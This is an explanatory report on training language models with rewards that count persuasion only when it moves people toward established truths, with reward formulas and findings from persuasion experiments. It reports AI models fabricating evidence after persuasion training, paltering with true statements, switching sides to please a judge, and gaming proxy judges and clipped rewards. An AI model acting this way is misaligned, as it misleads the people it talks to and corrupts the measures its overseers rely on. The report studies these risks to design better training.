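# Rewarding Language Models for Persuasion Only When It Moves People Toward the Truth

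## The proposal and the terms it uses

A truth-conditioned reward is a score for training a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model talks to someone and tries to change what they believe, and the score is positive only if the belief moves toward a fact established before the conversation. The hope is that training will produce a model that is good at convincing people of true things and poor at convincing them of false ones. No published system appears to combine every part of the scheme, so an imagined round of training is the easiest way to explain it.

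For example, a listener might initially assign a probability of 0.4 to the claim that sound travels faster through water than through air. Over a few messages, the model explains that water resists compression far more than air does, and that this outweighs water's greater density. The listener then raises the probability to 0.7. The training program looks up the claim's label, which the listener has never seen, only after the conversation. The label is "true", so the rise counts in the model's favour, and the program adjusts the model to make conversations of that kind more likely. If the label were "false", the same conversation would count against the model.

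The listener must not see the label, because a listener who could see it would adopt it whatever the model had said. Whether the model sees the label is a design choice that affects what the model learns. If the model is shown the label, it practises arguing for a known truth. Otherwise, it must first work out which side is right, and it loses reward whenever it argues well for the wrong one.

Researchers call that round an *episode*. The *persuader* is the model in training, and the *audience* is the person or model whose belief the experimenters measure before and after the persuader speaks. A *credence* is how probable someone takes a claim to be, from 0 to 1. The *belief shift* is the credence after the conversation minus the credence before it. In this episode, it is 0.7 minus 0.4, or 0.3. A fall in credence gives a negative shift, which is what the designers want when the claim is false.

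Experiments on human persuasion already measure belief this way. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had participants rate their belief in a conspiracy theory from 0 to 100, discuss it with a chatbot, and rate it again. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* that training on the final credence alone would reward the persuader for receptiveness it did nothing to create. Subtracting the initial credence avoids this, because a listener who starts and ends at 0.7 then gives the persuader no reward.

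Training also takes far more conversations than volunteers can comfortably supply. Liu and colleagues took their persuader through 1,800 scenarios twice, with four conversations per scenario each time, for a total of about 14,400 conversations of up to six turns. They therefore used a second language model as the audience. It played a character with a hidden psychological profile and was not itself trained. A model that stands in for human audiences during training and supplies the belief reading is called a *proxy judge*. To take the reading without disturbing the conversation, Liu and colleagues copied the dialogue after each reply and asked the judge three yes-or-no questions in the copy, including whether it was more open to the proposal than before. They recorded the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", then discarded the copy, so the persuader never saw the questions. The experiment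 has a persuader, a proxy judge and a reward for changes in the judge's attitude, but it has no truth labels. Its scenarios ask for agreement to a proposal, in settings such as healthcare or financial advice, and a proposal is not true or false in the way that a claim about sound is.

A *truth label* is a record of whether a claim is true. It is set before the conversation and must be independent of it. If the persuader could influence the label, for example because the label came from the audience's own verdict, it could earn its reward by winning over the labeller, and the scheme would reward persuasion whether or not the claim was true. Who should have the authority to write the labels is a separate political question, and the technical difficulties arise even for facts that nobody disputes.

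An *outcome reward* is a training score that depends only on the result of a conversation, not on how the persuader reached it. A truth-conditioned reward is an outcome reward, so a persuader that moved the listener from 0.4 to 0.7 by explaining compressibility would receive the same reward as one that did so by inventing an endorsement from a famous physicist.

### How a score changes a model

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, chosen according to probabilities that depend on its weights, the many adjustable numbers inside it. Reinforcement learning uses a score to change those weights. The model attempts the same task several times, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes the choices in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less so. This is why the experiment by Liu and colleagues used four conversations per scenario, with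 the reward for each one counted relative to the others in its group. They also penalised the persuader for drifting far from a frozen copy of a reference model, which limits how strange its behaviour can become as training raises its score. But the update doesn't take into account why an attempt scored well, so any habit that raises the score tends to become more common, including habits the designers didn't intend.

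The score can come from different sources. In preference training, it comes from people's choices between answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual recipe. Developers begin with a language model that can follow a user's questions. They collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Then they run reinforcement learning on the first model, using the reward model to rate its answers. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes preference training as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference.

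Preference training therefore already rewards a model for its effect on people, though for winning their approval rather than for changing their beliefs. Rewarding approval can end up rewarding persuasion too. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an article from a research group that studies how AI could help people reason, warns of this risk in conceptual research especially, because people are poor judges of its quality in the moment. A training process that rewards whatever they find helpful could easily select for persuasiveness over truth. On that view, some training for persuasion may happen without anyone intending it, and the question becomes what the reward for persuasion should depend on.

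### Where the aim comes from

The idea that some ways of persuading favour the truth predates chatbots. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, published on Slate Star Codex in 2017, Scott Alexander called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", one that is "stronger in the hands of the good guys", because in good conditions the side that is right can bring better evidence. A well-made documentary is symmetric, because a tobacco company can commission one as easily as a health agency can. Alexander acknowledged that logical debate is slow, doesn't scale, and works only on people willing to talk in good faith.

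Tom Davidson's *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) applied the distinction to AI. It defined an asymmetric persuasion technique as one that works much better for truths than for falsehoods, and a symmetric technique as one that works almost as well for either. In Davidson's plan, developers work in a secure environment to train a persuader to convince people of both true and false statements whose truth is already known. A second AI then studies the conversations and picks out the manipulative techniques, and a third learns to spot them. Davidson's setup includes an audience and truth labels, but it deliberately rewards the persuader for convincing people of falsehoods too, so that defenders can study how it manipulates them. He would never release that version of the model. A truth-conditioned reward instead reinforces only persuasion toward the truth,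 to produce a persuader that people might actually use.

Lukas Finnveden's essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) states the aim most clearly. Finnveden defined asymmetric persuasion by comparing how capable an AI is of persuading people of true things with how capable it is of persuading them of anything. He wanted the first to be high relative to the second because it is typically better for people to believe true things than false ones. The term *persuasive asymmetry*, meaning the degree to which a model is more persuasive for true claims than for false ones, expresses the same idea. Because the measure is relative, a model can improve on it by arguing better for truths or by arguing worse for falsehoods, and a method that achieves one may not achieve the other.

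Finnveden then explained why this won't happen by itself. It is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. Training follows what developers can measure, so a developer who simply iterates on persuasion will get a model that is persuasive about anything, and he warned against this. Developers also can't count on listeners to be easier to persuade of true claims than false ones. Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for truth in conversations with chatbots, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found only limited evidence of one.

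The truth label is meant to close this gap in measurement. With a label, it is as easy to score whether the listener came to believe something true as whether they changed their mind. Finnveden's essay proposes a similar idea as an audit rather than a training signal. He suggests that independent evaluators test whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after talking with an AI about related matters. If they do systematically worse, the AI may be misleading them. The training scheme relies much more heavily on this kind of measurement because it trains the model to raise the score.

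### Two simpler rewards

Developers already reward models for correct answers without involving an audience. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and lists it as the newest of the main stages of current training. It suits domains where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. Applied to the claim about sound in water, it would give the model full marks for answering "true", even if the listener's belief in the claim were still at 0.4. That is fine when the user only wants the answer, but it does little for someone who has no particular reason to trust the model and needs to be shown why the claim is true.

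The opposite simplification is to keep the audience and drop the label. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest experiment of this kind in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They built courtroom games from trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The persuader was a small open model playing the prosecutor. A larger model played the juror and reported its estimated probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The reward was the juror's final estimate minus its initial one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting, regardless of whether the accused had committed the crime.

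Training made the persuaders much more persuasive. Against a stubborn juror whose belief started at 0.1, the average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main prosecutor models and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. The persuaders also made things up more often. Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor a fixed list of evidence for each case so that they could count every *fabrication*, meaning a factual claim presented as evidence but not supported by anything on the list. The count rose from about one per game before training to more than six after 100 training steps. Fabrication also increased in two settings where the persuaders had received no training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. The model that played the juror also counted the fabrications, so the exact figures depend on how it read the transcripts, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold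 rise.

Wei and colleagues found that logical appeals were among the strategies associated with larger belief shifts, as were misrepresentation and false information. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest methods, so training could favour whichever was easiest to find. With a truth label, a prosecutor would lose reward for convincing the juror that an innocent person was guilty, assuming somebody had a reliable record of who was innocent. It could still gain reward by inventing evidence against a guilty person, because the label applies to the verdict and not the argument.

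### What the scheme depends on

Whether truth-conditioned training can work depends on whether good enough truth labels exist, whether the proxy judge remains a fair stand-in for people once a model is trained hard against it, and whether the behaviour extends to claims nobody has labelled.

Ground-truth labels are easy to get in some fields and nearly impossible to get in others. Forethought expects access to ground truth to become one of the main bottlenecks for AI tools that help people work out what is true, and notes that coding agents are good partly because it is easy to check whether code works. Forecasts can eventually be labeled, but a conceptual argument may never be. A wrong label is worse than none because it rewards the persuader for spreading the error.

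The judge is also a problem, because a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once a model is trained hard to raise it. This report calls that tendency *Goodhart pressure*, after Goodhart's law. A proxy judge is such a measure, and it is a weak one even before training begins. Moore (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found that language models simply prompted to act as the listener fail to reproduce how human beliefs change during a conversation. A persuader trained against such a listener may become expert at persuading it while learning little about how to move people, whether toward the truth or away from it.

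A persuader that favours the truth would be most useful on claims that nobody can yet label reliably, because where a reliable label exists, a person could often look up the answer. But without labels, there is no training signal. Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, was optimistic that strategies which work on questions with known answers would also help on questions without them, including parts of philosophy. That hope is reasonable, but training on labelled claims does not show that it is correct. A model could equally learn to argue for whatever is true or for whatever labellers tend to mark as true, and its behaviour on the labelled claims would be the same in either case.

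## How well models persuade people of true and false claims without this training

Training a persuader to favour the truth is worthwhile only if existing models don't already favour it and no easier method works as well. Several research teams have measured how far ordinary models move people toward true and false claims. None of these models was trained with a reward that depended on the truth, and the researchers told each one which side to argue in its prompt, the written instructions a model receives before a conversation. Most of the experiments recorded human participants' answers before and after the conversation, so they give the baseline that training would have to beat.

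### Two measures of asymmetry

Persuasive asymmetry compares the average belief shift toward the persuader's side when that side is true (T) with the average shift when it is false (F). Each average is positive when the audience moves toward the persuader's side overall. The asymmetry can be expressed as a difference, T minus F, or a ratio, T divided by F. A persuader that is equally effective for true and false claims has a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1.

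Neither the difference between T and F nor their ratio is enough by itself. Suppose a persuader moves people 10 points toward truths (T) and 5 points toward falsehoods (F) on a scale from 0 to 100, for a difference of 5 and a ratio of 2. Another persuader, with shifts of 2 and 1, has the same ratio but barely persuades anyone. A third, with shifts of 30 and 25, has the same difference as the first but misleads people five times as much. The ratio also stops making sense when F is close to zero or negative, which can happen if a model told to promote a falsehood argues against it instead. It is safest to report T and F alongside either summary.

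### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,724 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. The analysis included only people whose initial belief was between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to argue for or against the theory. In the first two experiments, the prompt explicitly allowed the model to lie and invent evidence.

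The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o further trained to remove its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. If a fall in belief counts as movement toward the truth, the shift toward the truth was 1.5 points smaller than the shift away from it, a ratio of about 0.9. The confidence interval for the difference ran from about 4 points in favour of the conspiracy theories to 1 point in favour of the truth, so the model may have been equally persuasive in both directions. Standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, had similar effects in the second experiment. It raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against, a ratio of about 1.1.

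In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The averages don't show this advantage for the truth. Promotion tended to persuade many people that there might be something in the theory, while debunking persuaded fewer people but led them to give up more of their belief.

Participants also rated the promoting model as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger. Preference training that used those ratings as a reward would therefore have favoured the model that was misleading people.

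In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues prompted the standard model to use every persuasive tool available without lying or inventing evidence, even if the conspiracy it was arguing for had never happened. Belief now rose by only 4.6 points when the model promoted a conspiracy, but still fell by 11.0 when it debunked one. The difference became 6.4 points and the ratio 2.4. Almost all of the improvement came from a smaller F, since the instruction did not make the model any better at persuading people of the truth.

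This design uses conspiracy theories as its examples of false claims, which is fairly accurate, since an automated fact-checker with web access rated 91% of the participants' theories as false and only 2% as true. But the only true claims anyone argued for were that conspiracy theories are wrong. GPT-4o's training text may have included many rebuttals of popular conspiracy theories, so the model might be less persuasive when arguing for an obscure or surprising true claim.

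### How the instruction worked

The instruction made GPT-4o's statements more accurate. When it promoted conspiracy theories, the share of its checkable claims that the fact-checker rated as clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The model could evidently distinguish true claims from false ones well enough to leave out most of the false ones.

Part of the drop in persuasion came from refusals. GPT-4o didn't really promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to, and belief fell by about 14 points in those conversations. Costello and colleagues read 60 of them and found that the model had often begun by advocating the theory, then turned against it while introducing accurate facts.

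The overall averages imply that belief rose by about 8 points in the other 85%. If so, refusals explain a little under half of the fall from 11.9 to 4.6, and weaker arguments explain the rest. Costello and colleagues also compared the two directions using only theories that the model was willing to argue both for and against. Promotion was still weaker, but by only 3.2 points, with a confidence interval from nearly zero to about 6. So when the model does argue for a false claim using accurate material, the ratio is probably closer to 1.4 than 2.4.

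What remains is mostly *paltering*, or misleading people with individually true statements. For example, a persuader could support a baseless story about a government plot by listing real occasions when that government lied, without mentioning that they were unrelated to the plot. Costello and colleagues found that promotion worked even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. In the experiment with the accuracy instruction, belief rose by 8.2 points in that quarter.

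Models seem to palter, or mislead people with true statements, without also lying mainly when they can't lie. Jones and colleagues let their persuaders say false things and found misleading statements without any outright false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. People find paltering hard to spot. The study's human raters agreed less about misleading statements than about any other category. A fact-checker that examines one sentence at a time will miss paltering, because each statement is true.

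Costello and colleagues later added a fourth experiment with newer models from four developers, bringing the total to 3,996 participants. When allowed to lie, the models still showed no consistent advantage for the truth, except for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. Refusal alone can therefore make a model much better at persuading people of truths than of familiar falsehoods, but only when the model recognises the falsehoods as false.

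The fourth experiment also had participants write mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Debunking greatly improved the posts, while promotion had little effect. People may half-believe a conspiracy theory without being ready to repeat it in public, so the size of the asymmetry depends partly on which outcome the researchers measure.

### Questions with known answers

A quiz gives cleaner truth labels because the researchers know the right answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, which was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. A follow-up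 study used the model DeepSeek v3. The researchers compared the share of correct answers with that of people who took the quiz alone, so the shifts below for these persuaders are in percentage points of accuracy, not belief.

| Persuader | Shift toward truth (T) | Shift toward falsehood (F) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards (Costello and colleagues) | 12.1 | 13.6 | −1.5 | 0.9 |
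| Standard GPT-4o (Costello and colleagues) | 12.9 | 11.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate (Costello and colleagues) | 11.0 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Liu, Salvi and colleagues) | 12.2 | 15.1 | −2.9 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek v3 (Liu, Salvi and colleagues) | 8.3 | 17.5 | −9.2 | 0.5 |
| Paid humans (Liu, Salvi and colleagues) | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

On these figures, the models in the quiz look better at misleading people than at informing them, partly because people had less room to improve than to get worse. In the study with Claude, people who took the quiz alone got about 70% of the questions right, so a truthful persuader could raise that score by at most 30 points, while a deceptive one could lower it by 70. Claude achieved about 41% of the possible gain and about 22% of the possible loss, a ratio of 1.9 in favour of the truth. Costello and colleagues largely avoided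 this problem by choosing people who started near the middle of the scale.

A cruder measure is how often people gave the answer the persuader wanted. They did so 89% of the time when Claude argued for the right answer and 46% when it argued for the wrong one. This gap overstates how much Claude's persuasion favors the truth, because it counts correct answers people would have chosen anyway as Claude's successes. A developer who relied on this measure could conclude that a model needed no further training even though it lowered people's accuracy whenever it argued for the wrong answer.

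Jones and colleagues studied when true claims are more persuasive than false ones. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another person in the fourth. The adviser was told to argue for one of the answers, whether or not it was correct.

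When participants were 50% confident in their initial answer, the models were only about 1 percentage point more likely to win them over to a true answer than to a false one. At 90% confidence, the gap was about 17 points. The gap grew almost entirely because participants who were right became much harder to talk out of their answer as their confidence rose. The advantage of true answers also depended on conversation. In the experiment that tested hints that only named an answer, true hints worked no better than false ones.

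This kind of advantage helps people least when they most need it. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. People also tend to consult chatbots about things they don't already know. The advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive. In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The contrast between humans and GPT-5 wasn't statistically significant, but it fits the idea that a skilled persuader can make a good case for almost anything.

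Jones and colleagues found that people learned to ignore an adviser that kept misleading them only when the experimenters told them the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, on a fifth question that participants had felt unsure about, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row won them over 89% of the time, compared with 90% for an adviser that had always been right. When another experiment used a question participants had answered correctly and with high confidence, the figures were 48% for the adviser that had always been wrong and 38% for the one that had always been right. With feedback, they were 21% and 67%.

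Liu, Salvi and colleagues found somewhat more resistance. When Claude argued for wrong answers, participants' agreement with it fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question over the ten questions, but it did not clearly fall when Claude argued for right ones. The greater resistance may be because their participants had money at stake and more questions in which to notice a pattern. Even so, the decline was slow, so this kind of learning gives only weak protection against a misleading persuader.

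### Arguing for what the model itself believes

Jones and colleagues point out that any advantage for the truth is hard to interpret, because the true answer to their questions was also the answer the model would have given if asked neutrally. The models may argue better for whatever answer they would give anyway, and the truth may have an advantage only because those answers are usually true.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to isolate the effect of belief by using questions without agreed answers, and so without truth labels. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. The researchers asked four models each of 300 questions several times, in different wordings, and kept the 145 on which every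 model's view was consistent. The models then debated each other in pairs, each arguing both for and against its own view, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

All four models won more often when they argued for their own view, and the same was true when a model tried to persuade the judge without an opponent. If this holds generally, a model that believes mostly true things will be somewhat more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones, even without this training. It will be most persuasive about false claims when it believes them.

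But this result may be due more to the judge than to the debaters. In the main debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing, which suggests that its own opinions decided many of the verdicts. Most models would probably also agree on many of the dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have, so a debater arguing for its own view would often be telling the judge what the judge already thought. In a separate comparison, another model rated the arguments that debaters made against their own views as clearer and more relevant, which is hard to explain if those arguments lost because they were worse. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's opinions influenced the results, that they had no human judges, and that their measure of what a model believes is weak.

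Carro and colleagues told debating models about a judge who leaned against the models' views, then let them choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side. A reward for persuasion alone would presumably encourage this switching.

### What a reward would have to add to an instruction

An instruction to be accurate raised GPT-4o's ratio from about 1.1 to 2.4 with almost no downside. A fair test would therefore compare a trained persuader with the same untrained model given that instruction, because beating the model without it would show very little.

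T, which the instruction left at about 11 points, has the clearest room for improvement. Wei and colleagues showed with their courtroom games that training can make models much more persuasive, at least to a model acting as the audience. But the skill could also carry over to false claims. If training raised T from 11 to 20 and F from 4.6 to 10, the difference between them would grow from 6.4 to 10, while the ratio of T to F would fall from 2.4 to 2. People would learn more from the model when it was right, but it would also mislead them more than twice as much when someone used it to promote a falsehood.

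A truth-conditioned reward also deals with paltering, or misleading people with true statements, better than an instruction to be accurate does. Such an instruction mainly constrains individual statements, so a model can follow it and still leave someone believing something false. The reward would penalise a persuader for raising belief in a false claim even if every statement it made was true. However, it would not penalise paltering in support of a true claim, just as it would not penalise inventing evidence for one.

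An instruction also works only while it stays in the prompt, and anyone who controls the prompt can replace it with permission to lie. Training changes the model's weights, so its effects might persist under a hostile prompt. To test this, researchers would need to give the trained persuader the same instructions Costello and colleagues gave GPT-4o in their first two experiments, and measure how far it still moved people toward false claims.

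GPT-4o could follow the instruction to be accurate because it already recognised most of the conspiracy theories as false. If a model is wrong about a claim, that instruction won't stop it from arguing for the error. Training with a correct label would at least penalise the model each time it persuaded someone of the error.

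## Turning belief change into a reward

Training a persuader this way requires a formula for the reward. Its inputs are the truth label y, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and the audience's credence before and after the conversation, p₀ and p₁. The choice of formula matters a great deal when the persuader is unsure whether the claim is true. If it can already tell, every formula that uses the label favours roughly the same behaviour.

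### Four ways to score one conversation

The simplest reward is the shift in belief toward the persuader's side. It equals p₁ − p₀ if the persuader argued for the claim and p₀ − p₁ if it argued against, and it does not depend on the label. Wei and colleagues trained their courtroom prosecutors on essentially this reward.

The signed shift adds the label:

(2y − 1)(p₁ − p₀)

The factor 2y − 1 is 1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, so a rise in credence increases the reward if the claim is true and decreases it by the same amount if the claim is false.

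The clipped shift is the signed shift with every negative value replaced by zero. It matches the literal wording of a rule that the persuader earns reward "only" if belief moves toward the truth. A persuader that misleads someone gets a reward of zero rather than a penalty.

The fourth reward comes from forecasting. A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is *proper* if forecasters get their highest expected score only by stating the probability they believe. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, traces the two best-known proper rules to Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952, and notes that weather and economic forecasters have long used such rules.

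For a single claim, the Brier score of a credence p is −(y − p)². A credence of 0.7 in a true claim scores −0.09, and the best possible score is 0. Good's logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so it is ln p for a true claim and ln(1 − p) for a false one. Under either rule, the designers set the persuader's reward to the improvement in the audience's score, which is the score of p₁ minus the score of p₀.

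In the earlier example about sound in water, the listener's credence rose from 0.4 to 0.7. The formulas give that conversation these rewards, depending on the label:

| Reward | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Plain shift, persuader arguing for the claim | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Signed shift | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clipped shift | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier improvement | 0.27 | −0.33 |
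| Logarithmic improvement | 0.56 | −0.69 |

The logarithmic numbers are larger mainly because of the units, and multiplying a reward by a constant doesn't change which behaviour earns the most. The balance between the two columns matters more. Under the signed shift, raising the listener's credence from 0.4 to 0.7 has a positive average reward if the claim is more than 50% likely to be true. The threshold is 55% under the Brier rule, halfway between 0.4 and 0.7, and very slightly higher under the logarithmic rule. The clipped shift has no threshold because it never penalises the persuader.

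### What each reward teaches an unsure persuader

Reinforcement learning favours the behaviour with the highest average reward. Suppose the persuader assigns the claim a probability q of being true and, for simplicity, can move the listener to any credence. Its expected reward is then q times the reward if the claim is true, plus (1 − q) times the reward if it is false.

The plain shift does not depend on q, so a prosecutor does best by making the juror certain of guilt, whether the evidence makes guilt 90% likely or 10% likely.

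The expected signed shift is (2q − 1)(p₁ − p₀), where q is the persuader's probability that the claim is true, and p₀ and p₁ are the listener's probabilities before and after persuasion. Because this is linear in p₁, the persuader maximizes its expected reward by making the listener certain that the claim is true if q is above 0.5, or certain that it is false if q is below 0.5. Even a persuader that gives a claim a 51% chance of being true does best by making the listener certain of it. It will push in the right direction more often than not, but it has no reason to convey how unsure it is.

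Clipping makes this worse. An upward push earns q(p₁ − p₀) on average, and a downward push earns (1 − q)(p₀ − p₁). Neither can be negative, so saying nothing, which earns zero, is never better than arguing. Even a persuader with no idea whether a claim is true maximizes its expected reward by arguing as forcefully as possible.

The bluff with the highest average reward isn't always toward the likelier side, either. Making the listener certain that a claim is true earns q(1 − p₀) on average, and making them certain that it is false earns (1 − q)p₀. The first is larger whenever q is greater than p₀. Suppose the listener gives a claim a 10% chance and the persuader gives it 20%. Pushing the listener to certainty then earns 0.18 on average if the push is up and 0.08 if it is down. The persuader does best by arguing for a claim it thinks is probably false, because the listener has much more room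 to move in that direction.

A proper scoring rule gives a different result. For the Brier rule, the expected improvement is

[−q(1 − p₁)² − (1 − q)p₁²] − [−q(1 − p₀)² − (1 − q)p₀²]

Multiplied out, this simplifies to

(q − p₀)² − (q − p₁)²

The first term depends only on where the listener started, so the persuader can't change it. The second term is zero when the listener ends at q and grows with distance from q in either direction. The persuader therefore maximizes its expected reward by bringing the listener to q, its own credence. For the logarithmic rule, the slope of the expected reward is q/p₁ − (1 − q)/(1 − p₁), which is also zero only at p₁ = q.

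Under the Brier rule, a persuader's maximum expected reward is (q − p₀)², the squared gap between its credence q and the listener's initial credence p₀. If the two are equal, the persuader can expect no gain from persuasion and does best to leave the listener's belief unchanged.

The next table gives the expected reward for a persuader with a credence of 0.6 and a listener who starts at 0.4. The largest value in each row shows which of the four final credences the persuader has the most incentive to produce.

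| Reward | Listener ends at 0.05 | Stays at 0.4 | Ends at 0.6 | Ends at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shift, arguing for the claim | −0.35 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Signed shift | −0.07 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Clipped shift | 0.14 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Brier improvement | −0.26 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| Logarithmic improvement | −1.06 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.47 |

A persuader can rarely move a listener to exactly 0.6, so the reward for near misses matters. A proper rule guarantees only that the expected reward is highest at the right endpoint. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) describes a stronger property, effectiveness, which means that a report closer to the forecaster's belief always has a higher expected score. The Brier rule has this property for a single claim because its expected reward depends only on the distance from q. If the persuader overshoots and leaves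 the listener at 0.7, its expected reward is still 0.03 out of a possible 0.04.

The two proper rules differ most near certainty. If a persuader lowers someone's credence in a true claim from 0.5 to 0.01, the reward falls by 0.73 under the Brier rule and 3.9 under the logarithmic rule, and the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the credence approaches zero. This discourages the persuader from creating false certainty, but it also lets a few extreme conversations or wrong labels dominate training, so developers who use the logarithmic rule usually need to set a floor on the probabilities.

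### Two limits on what a proper rule achieves

Scoring rules were designed for people who report their own beliefs. Here the listener's credence replaces the report, and the persuader can influence it only by talking. The expected reward is therefore highest when the listener ends up at the persuader's own credence, q, regardless of how they got there. Suppose the persuader's credence is 0.8 and the listener starts at 0.6 but moves only halfway toward any probability the persuader states. Honestly stating 0.8 would move the listener to 0.7, while claiming certainty would move them to 0.8 and earn the highest expected reward. A proper rule discourages exaggeration or invented evidence only when it would leave the listener with too extreme a belief.

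The other limit comes from the training algorithm. When developers compare each attempt at a conversation with the average of its group, many also divide the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. Liu and colleagues did this with the reward for each conversation's final outcome, but not with their turn-by-turn rewards. Dividing this way can cancel the benefit of a proper rule.

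Suppose the persuader believes each claim in a set with a credence of 0.8, and 80% of the claims are true. For each claim, half of the attempts leave the listener at 0.75 and half at 0.85. Under the Brier rule, attempts that end at 0.85 score 0.04 higher than those that end at 0.75 when the claim is true, and 0.16 lower when it is false. There are four true claims for every false one, so the two effects cancel, as they should, because 0.75 and 0.85 are equally far from 0.8.

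Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps the same size. Training now pushes the persuader toward 0.85 on four claims and back toward 0.75 on only one, with equal force on each claim. Over many rounds, this drives listeners toward certainty, just as the signed shift does. Developers can avoid the problem by subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation.

### Giving credit for each turn

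A conversation may include a strong explanation, a clumsy repetition and a useful reply to an objection. A single reward at the end gives all of them the same credit. The improvement in score can instead be split between turns without changing the total, using a method economists developed for prediction markets.

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) calls the mechanism a market scoring rule. The market displays a current probability for an event, and anyone may change it. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of their own probability minus the score of the one they replaced, so traders gain money if they improved the forecast and lose money if they made it worse. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that this avoids paying twice for the same information, because a trader who repeats the current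 probability earns nothing.

In the sum of all the payments, each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out and only the first and last scores remain. The sponsor therefore pays the same total whether one trader moves the forecast or a hundred do.

Each of the persuader's turns can take the place of a trader. Suppose the claim about sound is true and the listener's credence goes from 0.4 to 0.55, falls to 0.5 after a confusing second message, and ends at 0.7. The Brier improvements for the three turns are about 0.16, −0.05 and 0.16. They add up to 0.27, the reward for the whole conversation, and the confusing message gets its own penalty.

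Signed shifts add up in the same way, but clipped shifts don't. Clipping each turn separately would give rewards of 0.15, 0 and 0.20, or 0.35 in total, although the listener moved by only 0.30. A persuader could collect unlimited reward by repeatedly talking the listener out of a true belief and back into it, since the downward shifts would not be penalized. A designer who wants to clip at zero must therefore do so once, at the end of the conversation.

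Crediting a turn only with its immediate effect can still be misleading. A persuader might begin by asking what makes the listener doubtful, which changes nothing at first but allows a much better argument two turns later. Liu and colleagues therefore credited each turn with the belief changes from that turn to the end of the conversation. Their persuader won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the turn-by-turn rewards. The result supports this way of assigning credit, but the experiment had no truth labels, so it doesn't show what a persuader would learn if its reward also depended on the truth.

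*CIGPO* (2026) uses the same kind of increment with a known answer. It trains a model that reads evidence over several turns. The reward after each reading turn is the increase in the log probability that a frozen reference model gives to the correct answer. The reference model is a kind of audience, although the model in training is gathering evidence rather than persuading anyone.

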